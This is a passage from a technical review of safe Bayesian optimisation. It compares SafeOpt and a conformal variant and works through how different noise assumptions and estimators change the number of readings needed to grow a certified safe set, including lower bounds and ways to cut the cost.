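In the synthetic tests, a kernel whose length scale was three times too long pushed SafeOpt's violation rate above 30 percent for much of a 50-round run. The conformal version, with exact feedback, stayed below its 30 percent target throughout and reached 97.5 percent of the best possible value, compared with 94.5 percent for SafeOpt. When the kernel and norm bound were right, SafeOpt had no violations and reached 83 percent of the best value after 20 rounds. The conformal version, with a target rate of 10 percent, reached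 84.5 percent, so permitting up to two unsafe actions would have gained an operator 1.5 percentage points.

Further tests compared the two methods on film recommendations, where a rating below 4 counted as unsafe, and on a simulated chemical reactor with adjustable temperature and acidity. SafeOpt, with a guessed norm bound of 3, recommended films that users rated below 4, while the conformal version kept the rate of such recommendations within each target. On the reactor, the conformal version met its target at every noise level. SafeOpt met the same target only when the noise was large, because the noise widened its intervals.

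The film ratings were exact, and the noise in the other tests was normally distributed with a known variance. These results support using the method when the kernel or norm bound is wrong, but nobody has yet shown how it performs when the assumed noise tail is wrong.

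## What each noise model costs in growth of the safe set

Noise can slow the growth of the safe set, because each new action needs more readings. It can also stop the growth early, so that some safe actions are never added to the set, however many readings the operator takes.

### The reachable set

For a set S of certified actions and an accuracy ε, Sui and colleagues define R_ε(S) as S together with every action x′ for which some x in S satisfies

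f(x) − ε − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h.

Starting from the seed set and applying this rule until it adds nothing new gives the reachable set for accuracy ε.

Here ε is the full width of the confidence interval, or twice the half-width r. If the interval is valid, the estimate may still be r too low, and the lower bound is then f(x) − 2r. On the dial, where f(x) = 1 − x and h = 0, the certified region is therefore sure to approach only 1 − 2r. (The expansion steps in the first section approached 1 − r because they assumed an exactly correct estimate.)

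On the dial, halving ε halves the distance between the end of the reachable set and the true boundary. On other machines, a larger ε can cut off a whole region of safe settings. Suppose the margin falls gradually from 1 to 0.15 as the operator turns the dial, then rises again towards the best settings. With ε = 0.05 the operator can cross the low stretch, but with ε = 0.2 exploration stops where the margin falls to 0.2, and the operator never reaches the settings beyond the low stretch, including the best ones.

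With several safety constraints, the noisiest one can hold back the whole set, because an action must pass the test for all of them.

### How many rounds SafeOpt needs

In the notation used here, SafeOpt finds an action within ε of the best reachable one by any round t that satisfies

t ≥ C₁·β_t²·γ_t·(N + 1)/ε², with C₁ = 8/ln(1 + 1/λ).

N is the number of actions the operator could certify with perfect knowledge of f, and γ_t is the maximum information gain. (Tokmak and colleagues have λ⁻² in the logarithm because they put λ where the original formula has the standard deviation of the noise.)

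The proof considers a stretch of rounds in which the safe set does not grow. The width of the interval at each measured action is at most 2β_t·σ_{t−1}, and the squared posterior deviations at the measured actions sum to at most a constant times γ_t. The widths therefore shrink, and after about C₁·β_t²·γ_t/ε² rounds they are all below ε. At that point either the safe set grows or it already contains the whole reachable set. Each growth adds at least one action, so there are at most N + 1 such stretches.

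The bound is extremely loose. With dial positions 0.01 apart, noise of scale 0.1, λ = 0.01, ε = 0.05 and a failure probability of 0.001, it is about 270 million rounds, whereas a staged plan on the same dial needs about 1,700 readings, as shown below. The calculation uses the multiplier from Abbasi-Yadkori's thesis, with a small correction because the dial's kernel exceeds 1. The factor N + 1, about 100 here, allows for a safe set that grows one position at a time, but the bound would be more than a million rounds even without it.

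The formula is more useful for comparing noise models, because the noise enters mainly through β_t². If the multiplier β_t is ten times as large, the formula gives about a hundred times as many rounds.

### Slower growth and stopped growth

The bound on the number of rounds is finite if β_t²·γ_t grows more slowly than t. This condition holds for sub-Gaussian noise and the squared exponential kernel, because both factors grow like powers of ln t. A known corruption budget C adds the constant C/√λ to the multiplier β_t, so the safe set grows more slowly but doesn't stop growing.

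Chowdhury and Gopalan's TGP-UCB interval is a closer case. Its multiplier grows like t^(1/(2(1+α))), and solving for t gives a number of rounds of order

ε^(−2(1+α)/α),

apart from logarithms. That is ε⁻⁴ for finite variance and ε⁻⁶ for α = 0.5. Exploration is slow, but it gets as close to the boundary as the operator likes.

If the multiplier grows like √t or faster, the formula gives no finite number of rounds. The scenario-based interval of Tokmak and colleagues has such a multiplier. Its half-width on the dial stays around 0.31 for normally distributed noise of scale 0.1, so the operator is guaranteed to approach only 0.38.

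This limit comes from the analysis, because averages of independent normal readings do converge. The variance-only bound of Teutsch and colleagues has a similar defect when it must hold in every round. An operator can avoid both problems by changing the interval without changing the noise model.

For arbitrary noise within a limit E, the floor comes from the noise assumption, so better analysis cannot remove it. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (2026) derives a tight interval for this setting, so only a stronger assumption or a better gauge can narrow it.

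The condition can also fail for reasons unrelated to noise. Fiedler and colleagues point out that SafeOpt's exploration guarantee is empty if the information gain grows too quickly. The quadrotor experiments used a Matérn kernel with smoothness 1.5 and two parameters. By the growth rate that Chowdhury and Gopalan quote, γ_t then grows like t^(2/3), and β_t²·γ_t outpaces t even with sub-Gaussian noise. (Sharper estimates of γ_t restore the guarantee.)

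### The dial under each noise model

The table shows how many readings the operator needs at one position for an interval half-width of 0.025, which guarantees that the certified region approaches 0.95. The two columns of readings use failure probabilities of 0.001 and 0.000001 per position. The last column shows how far the region is guaranteed to extend if the operator takes 1,000 readings at every position, with a failure probability of 0.001. Each interval uses only the readings from its own position, and the slope limit of 2 extends the result to neighbouring positions.

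| Noise and estimate | Readings at 0.001 | Readings at 0.000001 | Sure to approach, with 1,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian, scale 0.1, plain average | 244 | 465 | 0.98 |
| The same, plus a corruption budget of 1 | 319 | 542 | 0.97 |
| Sub-Gaussian, scale rising from 0.05 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.8 | 61 at 0; 6,081 at 0.8 | 117 at 0; 11,607 at 0.8 | 0.87 |
| Standard deviation 0.1, Catoni's estimator | 259 | 494 | 0.98 |
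| Standard deviation 0.1, median of means | 3,537 | 7,074 | 0.91 |
| Standard deviation 0.1, plain average with Chebyshev's inequality | 16,000 | 16 million | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation 0.1, truncated average, f known to within 0.5 beforehand | 46,000 | 92,000 | 0.66 |
| Finite moment of order 1.5 (α = 0.5), median of means | 1.1 million | 2.2 million | 0.48 |
| Finite moment of order 1.5, plain average | 2.3 billion | 2.3 quadrillion | 0 |
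| Arbitrary noise within 0.1 | no number is enough | no number is enough | 0.80 |
| Unknown variance or unknown corruption budget | no number is enough | no number is enough | 0 |

(The median-of-means figures come straight from the formula. With whole groups, 3,537 becomes 3,584. Independent zero-mean noise within 0.1 has the same figures as the first row, and so does sub-exponential noise with ν = b = 0.1. The α = 0.5 rows assume v = 0.0316, a limit that any noise with standard deviation 0.1 also satisfies, and use the constants of Bubeck and colleagues.)

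For finite variance, the number of readings needed depends far more on the estimator than on the tails. For the same gauge, Catoni's estimator needs 6 percent more readings than the plain average does under sub-Gaussian noise, the median of means needs 14 times as many, and the plain average with Chebyshev's inequality needs 66 times as many. No estimator can do much better than the first few rows of the table, because Lugosi and Mendelson's lower bound for finite variance requires at least about 110 readings for a half-width of 0.025.

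For α = 0.5, the number of readings actually needed is much less certain. Lugosi and Mendelson's lower bound is roughly 490, while the median-of-means guarantee requires 1.1 million. About half of the 1.1 million allows for uneven group sizes, and much of the rest comes from other conservative constants. Both bounds grow at the same rate as the half-width shrinks, so they give the same proportional increase in readings for extra accuracy despite their different starting levels.

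Lowering the failure probability δ from one in a thousand to one in a million changes the ranking. It roughly doubles the number of readings most methods need, but multiplies it by 1,000 for the plain average with finite variance and by a million for the plain average with α = 0.5. *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (2025) describes this as a polynomial dependence on 1/δ and contrasts it with the logarithmic dependence of the median of means. The difference matters whenever a long run has to divide δ among many intervals.

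If noise is arbitrary but always within 0.1, a single reading gives an interval with a half-width of 0.1. The plain average with Chebyshev's inequality needs 1,000 readings to reach the same half-width. An operator with few readings may therefore expand the safe set further with the first interval, even though more readings may not narrow it and the Chebyshev interval would eventually shrink to zero.

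The floor also applies only in the worst case. If the errors are uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1, seven readings are enough for an average half-width of 0.025.

If every estimate is 0.025 too low, the lower bound at position x is 0.95 − x, so each step covers half of the remaining distance to 0.95. Measuring at seven positions certifies everything up to 0.943 as safe. In total, this takes 1,708 readings with sub-Gaussian noise, 1,813 with Catoni's estimator, about 24,800 with medians of means and 112,000 with Chebyshev's inequality. The chance that any of the seven intervals fails is at most 0.7 percent.

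### A lower bound from rare disasters

Some loss of growth is unavoidable, because the only evidence of danger can be very low readings that occur rarely. The previous section used this to show that an operator who knows only that the variance is finite can never leave the seed. When the operator knows a limit v on the noise moment, the same argument gives a minimum number of readings.

Consider two machines:

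- Machine A is the usual dial with margin 1 − x and a perfect gauge.
- Machine B has margin 1 − ε − x. Its gauge gives the same readings as A's, except that with probability p a reading is lower by M, where p·M = ε.

The average reading on B equals its true margin, so the noise has mean zero. Both margins satisfy the norm bound, the slope limit and the seed condition. Positions between 1 − ε and 1 are safe on A and unsafe on B.

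Until the first very low reading appears, the two machines look identical at every position. In n readings, none appears with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, whatever positions the operator chooses. Suppose a method is certain to go beyond 1 − ε within n readings on machine A. On machine B it then does so with probability at least (1 − p)ⁿ. A guarantee with failure probability δ therefore requires (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ δ, or

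n ≥ ln(1/δ)/(−ln(1 − p)), which is about ln(1/δ)/p for small p.

The moment limit determines how small p can be. For rare disasters, the moment of order 1 + α is about p·M^(1+α). Setting this equal to v, with p·M = ε, gives

M = (v/ε)^(1/α) and p = ε^((1+α)/α)/v^(1/α).

The number of readings is therefore at least about

v^(1/α)·ln(1/δ)/ε^((1+α)/α).

With v = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the results are as follows.

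| | α = 1 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of a disaster, M | 10 | 100 |
| Probability of a disaster, p | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Minimum number of readings | 688 | about 6,900 |
| Minimum for ε = 0.05 | about 2,760 | about 55,000 |

The minimum applies to the whole run until the operator passes 1 − ε, not to each position. For comparison, with v = 1 and α = 1, Catoni's estimator needs about 6,100 readings at each position to reach a half-width of 0.05, which corresponds to ε = 0.1.

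When the variance is finite, rare disasters are no worse than ordinary noise. If the gauge had normal noise with variance 1, it would take at least 955 readings to tell the two machines apart well enough to have an even chance of passing 1 − ε on machine A. The exponent in the bound is 2 for both kinds of noise. Rare disasters raise the exponent only when the variance is infinite. With α = 0.5 it is 3, so halving ε takes eight times as many readings instead of four.

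Other lower bounds use similar constructions. In one dimension, *Optimal Mean Estimation without a Variance* (2020) uses a variable that equals n^(1/(1+α)) with probability 1/(4n) and zero otherwise. The large value shifts the mean by n^(−α/(1+α))/4 but is absent from 78 percent of data sets of n readings. Bubeck and colleagues use a similar construction for bandits. For α = 1 and a gap of 0.1, one action gives a reward of 5 with probability 0.04 and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.02. A learner that does well on all such problems must try the worse action at least about 40·ln T times in T rounds.

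Unlike a bandit learner, which can learn about a worse action by trying it, a safe algorithm has to learn the same thing from actions it has already certified as safe.

If the low readings on machine B are real failures rather than gauge errors, a method that keeps the guarantee must, with probability at least 1 − δ, incur a failure before it would pass 1 − ε. The failure measures 10 units when α = 1 and 100 units when α = 0.5. The limit on the average margin allows such failures, which is another reason to limit the outcome itself when outcomes vary.

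### Ways to lower the cost

Every method in the table relies on repeating certified actions, but an operator can use fewer repeats where the margin is large. If the half-width at each position is a quarter of the true margin there, certifying dial positions up to 0.943 takes about 990 readings instead of 1,708. More than two thirds of those 990 readings are at the last two positions. This is a best case, because the operator doesn't know the true margin in advance.

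The number of repeats is still unrealistic for many experiments. Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned the quadrotor's linear controller in a total of 30 flights. At a failure probability of 0.001, the median of means needs 56 groups, so it can't produce an interval from 30 readings. Thirty readings at one dial position give a half-width of 0.07 for sub-Gaussian noise and 0.10 with Catoni's estimator. Repeating a measurement also doesn't remove any bias the readings share.

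**Robust estimates for the constraint only.** When the reward and the safety constraint are separate functions, only the constraint needs an interval with a safety guarantee. The operator can estimate the reward by ordinary kernel regression, and an error there reduces performance but not safety. This simplifies the computation but may not reduce the number of experiments, because one run of the machine usually gives a reading of both. If the constraint needs 3,537 readings, the operator still has to run the machine 3,537 times.

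SafeOpt's selection rule can waste some of this saving because it measures wherever any interval is widest, including the reward's. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that learning every function to the same accuracy can be restrictive when the functions' scales differ, and they suggest rescaling the data or the uncertainties. If the reward intervals are invalid, the algorithm may discard the best action, and SafeOpt's proof that it finds a near-optimal one no longer holds. The original SafeOpt gains nothing from this approach because its reward and constraint are the same function.

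With a larger initial safe set that lets the operator start from 0.9 instead of 0, certifying the dial up to 0.943 takes three positions instead of seven. The end point of 0.95 doesn't change, and a coarse estimate would have been enough at the positions this saves. A larger seed set helps more when growth would otherwise stop. On the machine whose margin dips to 0.15, a second seed on the far side of the dip lets an operator with ε = 0.2 reach settings that could never be reached from the first seed.

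The extra seeds need evidence that they are safe, which earlier runs under other conditions may provide. Berkenkamp and colleagues add the conditions, such as flying speed, to the kernel as a context. In their illustration, measurements in only one context let the algorithm certify a range of actions in another. This saves experiments but makes safety depend on the correlation between the two contexts assumed in the kernel. They must also assume that every context the algorithm encounters has at least one certified action.

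**Better sensors.** Under finite-variance noise, the number of readings needed is roughly proportional to the variance, so halving the noise scale cuts it to about a quarter. With α = 0.5, the same change cuts it to an eighth. Under arbitrary bounded noise, a better sensor is the only option on this list that lowers the floor. Halving E from 0.1 to 0.05 moves the worst-case end point from 0.8 to 0.9.

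When glitches dominate the variance, removing them helps more than reducing the ordinary noise. Take a gauge with ordinary noise of scale 0.1 that is also off by 5 units, up or down with equal chance, once in a thousand readings. Its variance is about 0.035, of which the glitches contribute 0.025. Catoni's estimator needs about 870 readings for a half-width of 0.025. Halving the ordinary noise reduces this to about 690, while removing the glitches reduces it to 259.

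The operator can use a smaller noise limit only after establishing it, and a calibration test too short to include a glitch will set the limit too low. A better gauge doesn't change how the machine behaves, so real failures remain just as rare and just as hard to foresee.
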